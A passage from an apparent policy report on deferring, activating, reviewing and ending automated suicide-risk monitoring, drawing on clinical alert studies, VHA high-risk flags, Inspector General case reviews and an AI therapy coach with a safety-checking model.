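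The second row of the table shows roughly how many assessments are missed when alerts are muted. For every 1,000 flagged visits, clinicians documented about 218 assessments with the pop-up and 36 without it, or about 180 fewer. In earlier testing without alerts, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one in 23 flagged patients later reported suicidal thoughts. If that rate held in the neurology clinics, about eight of the 180 missed assessments would have been of such patients. This estimate assumes that clinicians mute alerts at random, and the loss is much smaller when a psychiatrist mutes them because she has just done an assessment.

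Muting alerts could also mislead clinicians. A year before the trial, when there were no alerts, clinicians in the same clinics documented assessments at 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar predicted risk. With the icon alone, the figure was 4%. Clinicians who saw pop-ups at other visits may have come to take their absence as reassurance, although the trial did not test this. During a deferral, the icon should therefore show that a colleague has paused the alerts, and until when, so that nobody mistakes the lack of alerts for a low score.

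In the trial's pop-up group, clinicians decided to assess 121 times, but 58 of those decisions left no trace of an assessment in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down, some may have run out of time, and others may have clicked that answer just to get past the pop-up. Walsh and colleagues could not tell which had happened. They had already built a C-SSRS form into the software because clinicians wanted an easier way to document their screening. A deferral based on a recent assessment should therefore require the completed form, since a click is poor evidence that the interview took place.

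Clinicians also typed 40 optional comments into the alert. In 32, they reported whether they had screened the patient or that the screen was negative. In four, they called the alert inappropriate for the patient, and in two they reported deferring the screening, which put off an assessment but did not pause the monitoring. The small number reveals little about demand for deferral, because the alert did not prompt clinicians to comment. No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt within 30 days, but the trial was too small to show whether either design was safer.

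### When clinicians can choose "remind me next visit"

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what doctors did when an alert let them postpone its advice as well as refuse it. The pop-up was for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure in 15 primary care clinics. It recommended a drug and a blood test, and offered a specialist consultation. Doctors could not continue until they accepted the advice, overrode it with a reason from a list, or chose "remind me next visit".

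The pop-up appeared 1,243 times in a year. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and chose the reminder 182 times (14.6%). In 650 of the overrides, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If these count as postponements too, doctors postponed action on about two-thirds of the alerts. Some of them may have acted as well, because the software let them place an order and give a reason in the same alert.

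Of the 182 deferrals, 18 were followed by another deferral at the next visit, and some doctors kept deferring over several visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have valued the information but lacked the time to use it. They also suspect that doctors used deferrals to avoid giving the reason required for an override. A health system can remove that temptation by asking for a reason for both.

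One doctor also objected that the kidney alert appeared when he opened the chart, before he had met the patient. A suicide-risk alert may have to appear early so that the clinician knows to ask, but the option to defer should come after the interview, when she has information on which to base the decision.

A deferral of suicide-risk monitoring needs to expire on a calendar date rather than at the patient's next visit. People with kidney disease usually come back, but a patient who is becoming suicidal may stop coming, and then a reminder set for the next visit never appears.

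### How long a deferral should last

Hospitals have long dealt with a similar problem, when a patient's vital signs set off alarms for a known reason. NSW Health's *Recognition and management of patients who are deteriorating* (2025), the policy for public hospitals in New South Wales, lets the senior doctor responsible for a patient alter the standard limits that determine when staff must call for help. An acute alteration covers the time a treatment takes to work. It lasts at most 12 hours, after which the standard limits return, and a doctor must review the patient daily. A chronic alteration lasts for the whole episode of care and is for a patient whose normal readings fall outside the standard range because of a long-term condition. Southern Cross Healthcare's *Adult observations and use of early warning score (EWS) policy*, from New Zealand, gives the example of a marathon runner with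 a resting heart rate of 45.

Western Health's *Observations* (2023), a guide for staff at an Australian health service, shows how software can record what changes and for how long. The clinician selects the vital sign, marks the change as acute or chronic and enters the new values. For an acute change she also sets a duration.

Suicide-risk monitoring can use the automatic return to normal, but the chronic alteration fits less well. Some patients will always score high because of, say, an old suicide attempt, and their clinicians will want a long pause. But unlike a runner's harmless slow pulse, an old attempt still adds to the risk. It would be safer to raise that patient's alert threshold, so that staff hear about a rise above the usual score, and to review the threshold regularly.

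There is a little evidence that such changes can be safe. Monash Health's *Modifications to MET call criteria* (2024), a literature review, summarises a one-day survey of 430 inpatients in Melbourne. Clinicians had changed the criteria for calling an emergency team for 26 of them, always to require more extreme readings. The survey found no link with worse outcomes, but 26 patients are far too few to reveal a rare harm.

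No study has compared lengths of deferral for suicide-risk monitoring. Since Wilimitis and colleagues found the C-SSRS most accurate over the next week, seven days is a sensible limit for a deferral based only on an interview. If the patient also has a safety plan and a booked appointment, 30 days may be reasonable, provided that scoring continues. When a model predicts attempts over 30 days, a 30-day deferral lasts for the whole forecast period, so without new scores staff would never act on the forecast.

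With very short pauses, the problem is that the alert returns while the question is still open. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians who postponed a pop-up about smoking saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because it kept coming back. The study suggests a longer interval, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit. It does not recommend removing the pop-up, because clinicians responded to it much more than to a passive alert. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes an emergency-department alert about patients' ability to swallow. One recorded reason silences that alert for 24 hours, which works because the question is settled for the rest of the visit.

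### What should end a deferral early

A re-trigger should be something that undermines the clinician's reason for the deferral. The most obvious candidate is a jump in the score, but the threshold for high risk cannot serve as the trigger. The patient is usually above it already, so the deferral would end as soon as it began. The software needs to compare each new score with the score at the start. One possible rule ends the deferral when

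*p*ₜ ≥ min(2*p*₀, *p*₀ + 0.05)

where *p*₀ is the predicted risk at the start and *p*ₜ is the newest prediction. The deferral ends when the risk has doubled or has risen by five percentage points, whichever takes the smaller rise. For a patient who starts at 3%, the trigger is 6%. For one who starts at 20%, it is 25%, because waiting for 40% would be reckless. These numbers are only illustrative, and a health system should choose its own by applying several rules to past scores. According to Khan and Schnipper, staff at Brigham and Women's run new alerts silently for up to a month before clinicians see them, and a re-trigger deserves the same test.

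The rule has to compare predicted probabilities, not the ranks by which REACH VET selects patients. It also needs new scores during the deferral. REACH VET scores patients monthly, so a 30-day deferral might include only one score, and the Vanderbilt model ran only when a patient checked in. If a model counts visits and diagnoses, the appointment at which the clinician decided to defer may itself raise the score. Taking *p*₀ from the first score after the assessment enters the record would avoid most of these false re-triggers.

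Events can end a deferral even if no new score arrives:

- An emergency visit for self-harm or a mental health crisis should end it immediately. Other emergency visits, such as for a broken wrist, could prompt the clinician to check that her reason still holds.
- A missed appointment should end a deferral that relied on that appointment. Many missed appointments are innocent, so a telephone call is a proportionate response.
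- A change of clinician should end the deferral unless the new clinician adopts it, because it rests on the judgement of someone who no longer treats the patient.

Under the New South Wales policy, staff discuss with the patient, carers and family what getting worse looks like for this person, and add these "agreed signs of deterioration" to the standard ones. The psychiatrist could do the same while she writes the safety plan. If the veteran's brother knows that the veteran stops answering the telephone before a crisis, a call from the brother can end the deferral. Calls from family can also cover events that the health system's records would miss, such as treatment at a hospital elsewhere.

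### Who may silence whose alerts

In the United States, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) contain the current alarm rules for the hospitals it accredits. The goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals in January 2026 and added no new requirements, according to the trade publication OR Manager (2025). For its most important alarms, a hospital must have written policies on when staff may disable a signal or change its limits, and on who has the authority to set the limits, change them or turn them "off". Staff must also have a procedure for checking that individual alarms are set accurately and work properly.

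The Joint Commission's alarm goal does not mention risk scores, and it lets each hospital decide who may change an alarm limit or switch it off. It is still a good template because it treats these as separate powers. The Commission's goal on suicide requires written procedures for reassessing patients at risk of suicide and for monitoring those at high risk. The hospital must still follow these procedures when a model's alerts are paused.

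In New South Wales, the power to alter limits belongs to the senior doctor responsible for the patient or to a delegate, who can be a senior clinician such as a nurse practitioner if local guidelines allow it. A similar rule for suicide risk would let the treating psychiatrist, but not a dermatologist who happens to see the alert, defer monitoring. The dermatologist would still need some way to deal with the alert. In the kidney study, some doctors typed comments such as "Not PCP", meaning they were not the patient's primary care physician, and others replied that a specialist was managing the problem. A button that passes the alert to the responsible clinician would suit these cases better than a deferral.

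By default, clinicians should be able to silence only their own alerts. The clinician responsible for the patient may have good reason to silence alerts for the whole clinic, since otherwise each colleague will ask the patient the same questions. Even then, the emergency department should keep its alerts, because the patient may arrive there in a very different state from when the psychiatrist saw them.

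Requiring a second clinician's approval for every deferral would be slow, and at night there may be nobody to give it. It may also prevent fewer deferrals than managers hope. At the child-protection hotline, about a third of the reports labelled mandatory were not investigated, even though skipping an investigation required a supervisor's approval. A second approval is more useful for the riskiest requests, such as a repeated renewal or a deferral soon after a suicide attempt. The second clinician should look at the patient's record before agreeing, because otherwise the approval does not check the first clinician's judgment.

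Deferrals also have to keep working through shift changes, holidays and referrals. The Joint Commission requires a handover process that gives the person receiving the information a chance to discuss it. That discussion should cover active deferrals, their expiry dates and the events that would end them. When a clinician goes on leave, the software should have a deputy's name on record so that someone sees any alerts that resume during the absence.

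### A 30-day deferral, day by day

In this invented case, a 43-year-old bus driver attends a clinic whose model predicts suicide attempts over the next 30 days, with a threshold of 2%. The model rescores every patient each night and uses the re-trigger rule given above.

| Day | Score | What happens | State of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | A pop-up appears at her appointment. The psychiatrist finds no worrying answers on the C-SSRS, agrees a safety plan with her and books her in for day 21. She then defers pop-ups and outreach for 30 days | Scoring and icon on |
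| 1 | 2.7% | The assessment has entered the record, and the software sets the re-trigger at 5.4% | Scoring and icon on |
| 5 | 2.5% | A dermatologist opens the chart. No pop-up appears, but the icon shows who paused the alerts and until when | Scoring and icon on |
| 11 | 2.9% | Her family doctor diagnoses insomnia and prescribes sleeping tablets | Scoring and icon on |
| 12 | 5.8% | The new score passes 5.4% and ends the deferral. The psychiatrist is on leave, so the alert goes to her deputy, who telephones the patient | Everything on |
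| 13 | 5.8% | The patient tells the deputy that her husband has left and that she has thought about suicide. They revise the safety plan, and the deputy arranges to see her again in two days | Everything on |

A jump after an insomnia diagnosis is plausible, because McKernan and colleagues report that sleep problems, and even melatonin use, were strong risk factors in Vanderbilt's models.

The psychiatrist's decision on day 0 was reasonable. Her interview lowered the estimated risk from 2.6% to about 0.8%, based on the likelihood ratio of 0.32 calculated earlier for a C-SSRS without worrying answers. If the software had still applied that ratio in full on day 12, it would have reduced the estimate from 5.8% to about 1.9%, just under the threshold, and the alert would not have returned. But the interview took place before the husband left, so it could not provide reassurance about the risk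 afterwards.

Under full removal, the clinic would have had no new score on day 12, and the patient might have waited until day 21 for anyone to ask about suicide. The same could have happened with a model that scored patients only at check-in, because it would have run on day 11, before the family doctor entered the diagnosis, and not again until day 21. The rule could also have failed, since a score of 5.3% would have left the deferral in place. In many real cases, a jump like hers would be a false alarm, and the deputy would make an unnecessary telephone call.

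### How deferrals go wrong

| Failure | Sign in the records | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Endless renewal | A clinician renews a deferral repeatedly without a new assessment | Require a new interview and a second clinician's approval |
| Blanket deferral | A clinician or clinic defers most flagged patients, often for the same reason and the maximum time | Check the workload and the threshold, and review a sample of the patients |
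| One clinician silences another's alerts | Colleagues see the patient during the deferral without a pop-up, while the clinician who ordered it has no further contact with him | Restrict the deferral to that clinician's own alerts and tell the colleagues |
| Orphaned deferral | The clinician has left or handed over the patient, but the deferral continues | End it unless the new clinician adopts it |
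| Deferrals that hardly last | Re-triggers end most deferrals within a few days, and the patients turn out to be no worse | Adjust the re-trigger, or stop offering deferral for these patients |

Endless renewal of a deferral is hard to notice because each renewal can look reasonable by itself. Software for bedside monitors offers one way to catch it. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a program called Alarm Advisor, which counts how often staff silence the same alarm. In the intensive care unit that tested it, five silences within 30 minutes could bring up a message that let the nurse adjust the patient's limits. Alarm Advisor never showed this message for the most serious alarms, such as an extremely fast heart rate.

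A suicide-risk system could count how many times a patient's deferral is renewed over several months. After the second renewal, it could prompt the clinician and a colleague to reassess the patient and the score together. They may find that the model keeps giving too much weight to something old in the patient's record. Raising his individual alert threshold would then suit him better than another deferral. They may also find that nobody has asked him about suicide since the first deferral.

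## Switching monitoring on, reviewing it and ending it

An unreviewed deferral can leave a patient without help, and if nobody reviews active monitoring, the list of monitored patients grows until staff stop taking it seriously. Someone therefore has to decide when to start monitoring, whether to continue it and when to stop. VHA staff have made similar decisions since 2008 using a high-risk flag. They place, continue and remove the flag without a model, and must document each step. The flag is a good precedent for how clinicians might activate monitoring, but we cannot use it to judge how well automated monitoring would work.

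### How staff place a high-risk flag

Suicide prevention coordinators manage the flags at VHA hospitals. A clinician who is worried about a patient sends the coordinator a referral to review. The grounds for a flag include a verified report of a suicide attempt, serious suicidal thoughts, and warning signs such as a threat of self-harm, according to *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* (2021). If the coordinator places a flag, a warning appears whenever any provider opens the patient's record. The coordinator also adds the patient to the hospital's high-risk list and checks that the patient's primary care and mental health clinicians have reviewed the care plan.

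A flag brings extra care as well as a warning. In 2017 the VA's independent Inspector General recommended that each newly flagged patient have a safety plan within seven days, at least four mental health visits within 30 days and a case review within 90 days. The VHA now measures whether hospitals do this.

The warning also reveals something very private to everyone who opens the record, including a physiotherapist treating a sore knee. VHA Directive 1166, the policy on record flags since November 2023, therefore sets two conditions for any flag. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) explains that staff must need the information at the first moment they deal with the patient, and that the risk must outweigh the loss of privacy. The same test could apply to activating automated monitoring, which would often pass more easily because a score can go to one nurse instead of every reader of the chart.

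From 2014 to 2016, staff placed new flags on 47,015 patients. About 40% of these patients had a documented suicide attempt in the previous 30 days, and about 40% had a psychiatric admission. Since 16% had both, roughly 36% had neither. A computer could have found either event in the record, but staff flagged this last group for other reasons.

Activating automated monitoring would suit patients who worry a clinician but do not meet the criteria for acute high risk. For example, a grieving farmer who has been giving away his tools might not qualify for a flag if he has not attempted suicide or, as far as his doctor knows, spoken of it.

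### The 90-day review

The coordinator must review each flag at least every 90 days. A review includes a consultation with the patient's clinicians, a new risk assessment and a check of the safety and treatment plans. The coordinator then continues or removes the flag. A flag has no maximum length, and it stays on if nobody does the review.

Staff often missed the deadline. Within 100 days of placing the 47,015 new flags, they had continued 54% and removed 4%, while 1% of the patients had died before a review. For the other 41%, no further action was recorded. These figures are a decade old, and the VA has since begun to check whether reviews happen on time. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (Nieser and Harris, 2024) describes five VA quality measures for flagged patients, one of which counts case reviews done between day 80 and day 100.

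Reviews every 90 days also start too late to cover the most dangerous period. Of the 316 patients who died by suicide within a year of getting a flag, 82 died in the first month and 119 in the first two. The seven-day safety plan and the early visits have to protect patients during those weeks. The 90-day reviews are mainly for deciding whether the flag should end.

Since 2021, coordinators have documented these decisions on a national template. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-MH HRS PATIENT RECORD FLAG Install Guide* (2021) lists the template's fields as short codes, which the table below paraphrases.

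| Step | What the coordinator can record |
|---|---|
| Someone reports new suicidal behaviour | Place a flag, do not place one, or note that the patient already has one |
| Placing or continuing the flag | The coordinator assigned to the patient and the date of the next review |
| Transferring the flag | The two hospitals and the date |
| Removing the flag | Clinical review; stress and coping; suicidal plans and intent; recent self-harm; psychiatric admissions; access to lethal means; ability to stay safe; engagement with mental health care |
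| After removal | Whether the patient will get supportive messages, and if not, why |

The template calls for more reasons to remove a flag than to place one. This fits the earlier argument that clinicians need stronger grounds to defer monitoring than to activate it. The named coordinator and the review date are just as important, because without them nobody is responsible for the flag.

According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA-MH HRS PATIENT RECORD FLAG TEMPLATE UPDATE Install Guide* (2024), the updated template's text on mental health appointments refers to what staff "offered" instead of what they provided. This is fairer to a hospital whose patient declines to come, but a flagged patient can have a complete record of offers without having seen anyone. A reviewer therefore needs to know which appointments the patient attended.

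A more serious weakness of the template is that filling it in does not change the flag. The coordinator has to switch the flag on or off separately, so either step can happen without the other. A system for activating monitoring should combine the two steps, so that the change takes effect only when the clinician saves the note.

### Suicide after a flag begins and ends

*Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* followed the flagged patients for a year after staff placed their flags and for a year after staff removed them. A rate per 100,000 person-years is the number of deaths expected if 100,000 people spent a year at that level of risk. The hazard ratio compares the suicide rate during the year with the rate among VHA patients who had no flag, adjusting for age, gender and race or ethnicity.

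| | After activation | After inactivation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 47,015 | 41,251 |
| Deaths by suicide within 12 months | 316 (1 in 149) | 166 (1 in 248) |
| Rate per 100,000 person-years, first month | 2,058 | 600 |
| Rate per 100,000 person-years, 12 months | 682 | 408 |
| Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 21.0 (18.6–23.7) | 12.4 (10.6–14.6) |

The hazard ratio of 12.4 compares veterans whose flag was removed with millions of veterans who never had one, most of whom had never been in a suicidal crisis. It therefore does not show that removing a flag makes a patient 12 times more likely to die. Adjusting for age, gender and race or ethnicity does not make the groups comparable, because it leaves out past attempts, diagnoses and the other reasons staff placed the flag.

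The fall from 682 to 408 also doesn't show that staff remove flags safely. Suicide risk usually falls in the months after a crisis, whatever staff do, and coordinators choose to remove the flags of patients who seem better. The 408 figure also covers only patients whose last recorded flag action was the removal, so it leaves out people who got worse and were flagged again, some of whom probably died. To learn whether removal itself does harm, researchers would have to compare patients whose flags were removed with patients at similar risk whose flags were continued at the same review.

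A first-month rate of 600 per 100,000 person-years is about 50 deaths per 100,000 patients in that month. In 2018 the top 0.1% of patients in the REACH VET model had a monthly rate of about 54 per 100,000. The years and groups differ, but a patient whose flag has just ended seems to be in about as much danger as one the model would have put on its outreach list. It makes little sense to telephone patients on that list but stop all contact with a patient whose flag has just ended.

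Staff could keep every flag on for longer, but the warning would then be more common and easier to ignore. They placed about 43 new flags a day, and each lasted 185 days on average, so roughly 7,900 patients had one of these flags at any time, compared with 6,276 on the REACH VET list. If staff had waited another 30 days before each removal, about 1,100 more patients would have had an active flag on a typical day. About seven patients a year died by suicide in the 30 days after their flag was removed, and no one knows how many of them keeping the flag would have saved.

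### A contested removal in San Diego

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies in Mental Health Care Prior to a Death by Suicide* (2019) shows how removing a flag can go wrong. In summer 2017, a veteran in their 20s told their psychiatrist about a recent suicide attempt. The psychiatrist rated the risk as high, and the lead suicide prevention coordinator later placed a flag, which staff continued twice.

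Early in 2018 the patient reported new self-harm and then missed several appointments. In late winter the patient told the assigned coordinator by phone that they were less depressed and had fewer suicidal thoughts. The coordinator called again about 30 and 45 days later but did not get through. That spring, more than two months after the last conversation, the coordinator emailed the lead coordinator to request the flag's removal.

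According to the email, primary care and psychiatry were following the patient, but the patient had last visited primary care a year earlier, had last seen psychiatry early in 2018 and had no appointment booked with either. The lead coordinator removed the flag a week later and notified the primary care provider and the psychiatrist. Both acknowledged the notice within three days, but the psychiatrist did not recall anyone asking for an opinion before the removal.

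That summer the patient came to the emergency department with thoughts of suicide, declined admission and went home with a follow-up plan. A psychiatry resident had rated the short-term risk as low, partly because of the patient's religious beliefs. Staff could not reach the patient afterwards, and the patient soon died by suicide.

The Inspector General concluded that the coordinator could hardly have made an informed decision without current information. With more outreach in the spring, the patient might have returned to treatment and kept the flag. The VHA accepted the recommendation to write a national procedure, but said its own review of the care had found "no contributing factor in the death".

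The dispute is partly about which part of the care mattered. The VHA's reply dealt mainly with the emergency department, where the missing flag probably made little difference because staff recognised the danger anyway and put the patient under constant observation. The missing flag more likely did harm in the months before that visit, when a flagged patient would have received more calls. The patient might not have answered them, so the Inspector General was right to claim only that outreach could have helped.

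The decision was poor whether or not it contributed to the death. The coordinator's only new information was that the patient had stopped answering, yet the coordinator used an old, reassuring conversation to judge the patient's current state. A second person approved the removal, but checking the appointment list would have revealed the mistake in the email. The investigators could not arrange an interview with the coordinator, who had left the VHA by the time they arrived, so they relied on what the coordinator had written at the time.

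At the time, VHA rules gave coordinators 24 hours to place a flag after deciding that a patient needed one. The rules set no fixed deadline for removing a flag and required only that staff act promptly once the high risk was over. A health system that lets clinicians activate monitoring could easily fail to set a deadline for ending it, because starting monitoring feels more urgent than stopping it.

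### Ending monitoring in steps

A 2020 VHA notice requires a coordinator who wants to remove a patient's flag to consult the treating clinicians, review the record, complete a safety plan with the patient and document evidence that the risk has fallen. For a year after the removal, the coordinator must send the patient brief supportive messages every month, which the VHA calls caring communications. The VA has since introduced standard national letters for these messages. ISRCTN (2023), a public registry of clinical trials, lists a study of letters to veterans whose flags have ended. The study had finished recruiting but was still under way in August 2025, so the benefit for this group remains uncertain.

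Automated monitoring could follow the same pattern. When a flag ends, the software could lower that patient's alert threshold for some months, so that even a modest rise in the score alerts the coordinator. Monitoring would then continue with little effort after staff have stopped calling every week. If the patient has dropped out of care, however, no new information enters the record, and the score may stay flat or even fall. The coordinator should therefore contact any patient who has been out of touch for a long time, whatever the score.

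A later case shows that written rules alone are not enough. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Care Provided to a Patient Who Died by Suicide* (2026) concerns a patient in their early 40s at the Marion VA Health Care System in Illinois. Staff flagged the patient in 2022, removed the flag in early 2023, and reinstated it that summer after the patient described suicidal thoughts with a plan. They removed it again in early 2024, and the patient died that spring.

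Nobody told the patient about the flags or the second removal, and a procedural error left no note of that removal in the record. About four weeks before the death, the patient told a mental health nurse practitioner about thoughts of being "better off dead". A remark like that so soon after a removal should reach the coordinator automatically and prompt a new review. At Marion, a coordinator learned of the death about two weeks later, from an acquaintance of the patient. In May 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on documenting removals and notifying patients, after judging that the hospital had carried it out.

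### What an activation switches on

A clinician who activates automated monitoring has to change more than the patient's place on a list. If the farmer's doctor only tells the software to score him, his nearly empty record will go on producing a low number, and nobody will call him. She needs to be able to choose from several settings:

- more frequent scoring, which suits patients whose records change often
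- a lower personal threshold, which suits patients whose scores are informative but just too low to prompt action
- prompts after particular events, such as a missed appointment or an uncollected prescription
- scheduled calls that do not depend on the score

For the farmer, the doctor should choose the last two. For a veteran whose VHA flag has just been removed, the first two may be enough. Either way, someone has to agree to receive the prompts before the monitoring starts. The activation needs a named reviewer, as a VHA flag does, and at the review the doctor should see the farmer or at least speak to him. If she can't reach him, the monitoring should continue while she tries.

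The flag's 90 days would be too long to wait before first reviewing such an activation. The clinician's concern is recent, and she will know much more after a second conversation. A review after two weeks would catch monitoring that she no longer needs or that is too weak for a patient who is getting worse. No study has compared review intervals for automated monitoring.

Switching on monitoring for a whole group is much harder to justify. Under the two conditions in Directive 1166, staff have to weigh the risk against the loss of privacy for a particular person. If a psychiatric ward activated monitoring for everyone at admission, the rule would be simple and no patient could be missed by mistake, but staff would skip that step and get a list too long to act on. A ward that believes all its patients need the same monitoring should defend that as a general policy, with evidence and a way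 for patients to object, and not record it as dozens of individual clinical decisions.

### A therapist's switch for an AI coach

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the closest working examples of a clinician's on-off switch. Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 clinicians, offers patients an AI coach to talk to between therapy sessions. The coach is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce written replies. Patients had used it for 352,649 conversations.

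The system monitors suicide risk using conversations instead of a health record. While the coach reads each message, a second language model checks it for signs of danger, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms and violence at home. If the concern is mild, the system asks the patient whether they are safe and suggests resources. If it is serious, such as active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the patient's therapist.

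Therapists have a control panel where they can read their clients' conversations and see safety alerts. They can switch the coach on or off for one client or for all of them. The software can stop a conversation by itself for safety reasons, but the therapist decides whether the client gets the coach back.

The design has a drawback that the VHA's flag does not. The second model can check only what a client writes to the coach, so a therapist who switches off the coach also ends the safety checks. A therapist might do this for a good reason, perhaps because a client has started to rely on the coach instead of practising what they learned in therapy, without intending to stop the alerts about suicide risk. A safety pause causes the same problem. It ends a conversation that may have become unsafe, but the client loses both the coach and the monitoring when the system has rated the danger highest.

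Scult and colleagues acknowledge that a client could turn to a general chatbot instead, but they think this is not a great problem because, in their experience, clients value a supervised tool that knows their situation. They offer no figures on what clients did after losing access, and clients in crisis may behave differently from others. A therapist who switches off the coach should therefore tell the client whom to contact between sessions, and should speak to the client soon after a safety pause. The control panel could help by prompting the therapist, when they switch the coach off, to specify what will replace the checks.

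The company's reviewers also found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. The company adjusted the threshold and reports that unnecessary interruptions fell without making the model worse at detecting real danger. Adjusting the threshold is better than leaving each therapist to switch off a coach that interrupts too often. However, three of the five people who wrote the paper work for Grow Therapy, and it does not compare suicide attempts among clients with and without the coach. It shows that therapists can have such controls at a large scale, but not that the controls keep clients safer.

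### Monitoring teenagers' messages

Monitoring what people write outside health care is more intrusive. In *Automated Monitoring of Suicidal Adolescents’ Digital Media Use*, Biernesser, Zelazny and colleagues (2021) asked 15 recently suicidal teenagers, 12 parents and 10 clinicians in Pennsylvania about a proposed system. They spoke to the teenagers and parents in 2018 and the clinicians in January 2020, before chatbots like Grow Therapy's coach were common. With permission from a teenager and their parents, software would read the teenager's posts and messages and alert the teenager's clinician if it found language that suggested suicidal risk. The system did not exist, so the answers don't show how people would react to a real alert.

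The teenagers were divided on monitoring in general. Some compared it to having every telephone call recorded. Others used secondary Instagram accounts to be honest with a few trusted friends and feared losing that freedom. But all of them accepted monitoring when someone's safety was at risk, for example after a disclosure of self-harm. They also preferred software to a human reader, because a clinician would then see only the worrying passages.

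That preference supports activating monitoring for a particular patient at a particular time rather than permanently monitoring everyone in treatment. It also suggests that families should be able to accept some kinds of monitoring and refuse others. One parent was more comfortable with software reading social media, which was already public, than text messages. A family could allow only social media monitoring, and a clinician could activate it on those terms. This would miss some information, but so could broader monitoring, because a teenager who feels trapped can open a secret account. One parent in the study discovered such an account after a call from the school district.

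Before activating monitoring, the clinician should agree with the family on what will happen after an alert. Seven of the 12 parents had taken away their child's phone as a punishment, and the clinicians warned that children will not confide in their parents if they expect to lose the phone. A teenager who learns that alerts lead to confiscation will write more carefully, and the monitoring will miss signs of suicide risk. Many of the teenagers also doubted that software could understand how they talk online, so adults should respond to a first alert by asking the teenager about it rather than making accusations.

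When the patient is a teenager, both the teenager and a parent may have a say in whether monitoring starts. In *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a parent's permission alone may destroy the teenager's trust, while the teenager's agreement alone may not be enough in an emergency that requires the family's help. They want health systems to settle the consent procedure in advance and explain it in language a teenager can understand. They also want any rules for breaking confidentiality to be narrow and transparent, and require a person to review the case first. They would not let a model's output alone trigger a call to emergency services or a notice to the parents.

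Their caution is reasonable because a false alarm can send someone in this group to an emergency department unnecessarily, or cause a family quarrel or trouble at school. Li and colleagues found no published trial that followed such a system from the alert to the staff's response, so nobody can yet compare these harms with the benefits.

### Telling patients and asking them

Adults face a simpler version of the same problem. Under Directive 1166, the coordinator must tell patients about their flag. Patients who don't know about it may well not understand why a stranger keeps calling them. The Inspector General thought that failing to do this at Marion may have left the patient with a poor understanding of the care on offer and less willing to take part in it. Staff there had also ignored the patient's wishes about when to call.

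The 2018 recommendation went beyond telling patients about monitoring, since it included a right to opt out and consent that expires after a year. Renewing consent in person would take a lot of staff time if a whole population were routinely scored. The VHA model scored about 6.28 million people, so staff would have to renew consent with about 17,200 of them every day. At two minutes each, that is more than 570 hours of conversation a day. A letter or a message through the patient's online account would take far less staff time, though some people would never read it.

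The health system must then decide what to do when a patient does not reply. If monitoring stops, it will stop for many people who never objected, including some who have withdrawn from everyone because they are suicidal. If it continues, consent has not really expired. A workable compromise is to continue scoring for a short, announced period while staff try another way to reach the patient. After that, the health system should follow the rule it described when it first asked for consent, since changing it later would defeat the purpose of asking.

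An individual activation is easier, because the clinician is usually talking to the patient already. The farmer's doctor can explain that a nurse will call him if he misses an appointment, ask whether he agrees and find out when he is likely to answer. His consent can last for the 60 days of the activation, and she can ask again at the review. If he says during the conversation that he doesn't want anyone to call because it will soon make no difference, she should assess him that day.

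### When the patient and clinician disagree

A patient who opts out may have a considered objection to software reading psychiatric notes, or may be trying to avoid detection, and a clinician may not be able to tell which. Biernesser and colleagues note that some patients hide suicidal intent because they want to carry out a plan or avoid more restrictive treatment. This is a good reason to talk to a patient who suddenly opts out after a crisis, but it doesn't justify treating every opt-out as a warning sign, because patients would then have to give up their privacy to prove that they are well.

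The responses proposed below would respect both concerns when the patient is an adult with the capacity to decide, meaning one who can understand the choice and weigh its consequences. No trial has tested these responses.

| Disagreement | Response |
|---|---|
| The patient wants the calls to stop, but the clinician is worried | Find out what is wrong with the calls. A different caller, time or method may be enough, and scoring can continue if the patient agrees |
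| The patient wants to opt out of everything | Explain what will stop, then stop the scoring. Clinicians continue to ask about suicide at appointments |
| The patient wants monitoring, but the clinician sees no need | Ask why, and activate it for a short time. The request may be a way of asking for help |
| The patient has opted out, and staff now believe that they are in immediate danger | Assess the patient and use the normal emergency procedures |

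In the last case, staff who already believe that the patient is in immediate danger learn almost nothing from a score and can act without one. They may still be tempted to switch the scoring back on without telling the patient, because a life may be at stake. If the patient later discovers the secret monitoring, they may stop telling clinicians the truth, and so may other patients who hear about it.

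An opt-out, like a deferral, should be visible in the chart so that staff do not mistake a missing icon for a low score. A neutral message that no score is available would be enough, and would not reveal why. The patient should be able to return to monitoring at any time with one request, without giving a reason.

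## Writing the explanation: what to record and in what form

The San Diego case showed that a lot can depend on what staff write down at the time. The 2018 recommendation requires an explanation for every deferral or activation but doesn't define what counts as one, so a health system has to decide what to ask, how much the clinician must type and who will read the answer.

### What a recorded reason is for

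Most of what we know about recorded reasons comes from medication alerts, the pop-ups that warn prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found little literature on why health systems collect reasons. They list four common purposes, which apply equally well to suicide risk. The table applies them to the bus driver whose psychiatrist paused pop-ups and outreach for 30 days.

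| Purpose | What the record needs | In the bus driver's case |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the clinician knew the risk | The score she saw and her own findings | A score of 2.6%, and an interview with no worrying answers |
| Informing the next clinician | What is paused, the plan and what would change it | Safety plan agreed, appointment on day 21, deputy named |
| Making the clinician think | A question to answer before the pause starts | "What do you know about this patient that the score does not reflect?" |
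| Improving the system | A standard code and the version of the model | "Assessment already done" |

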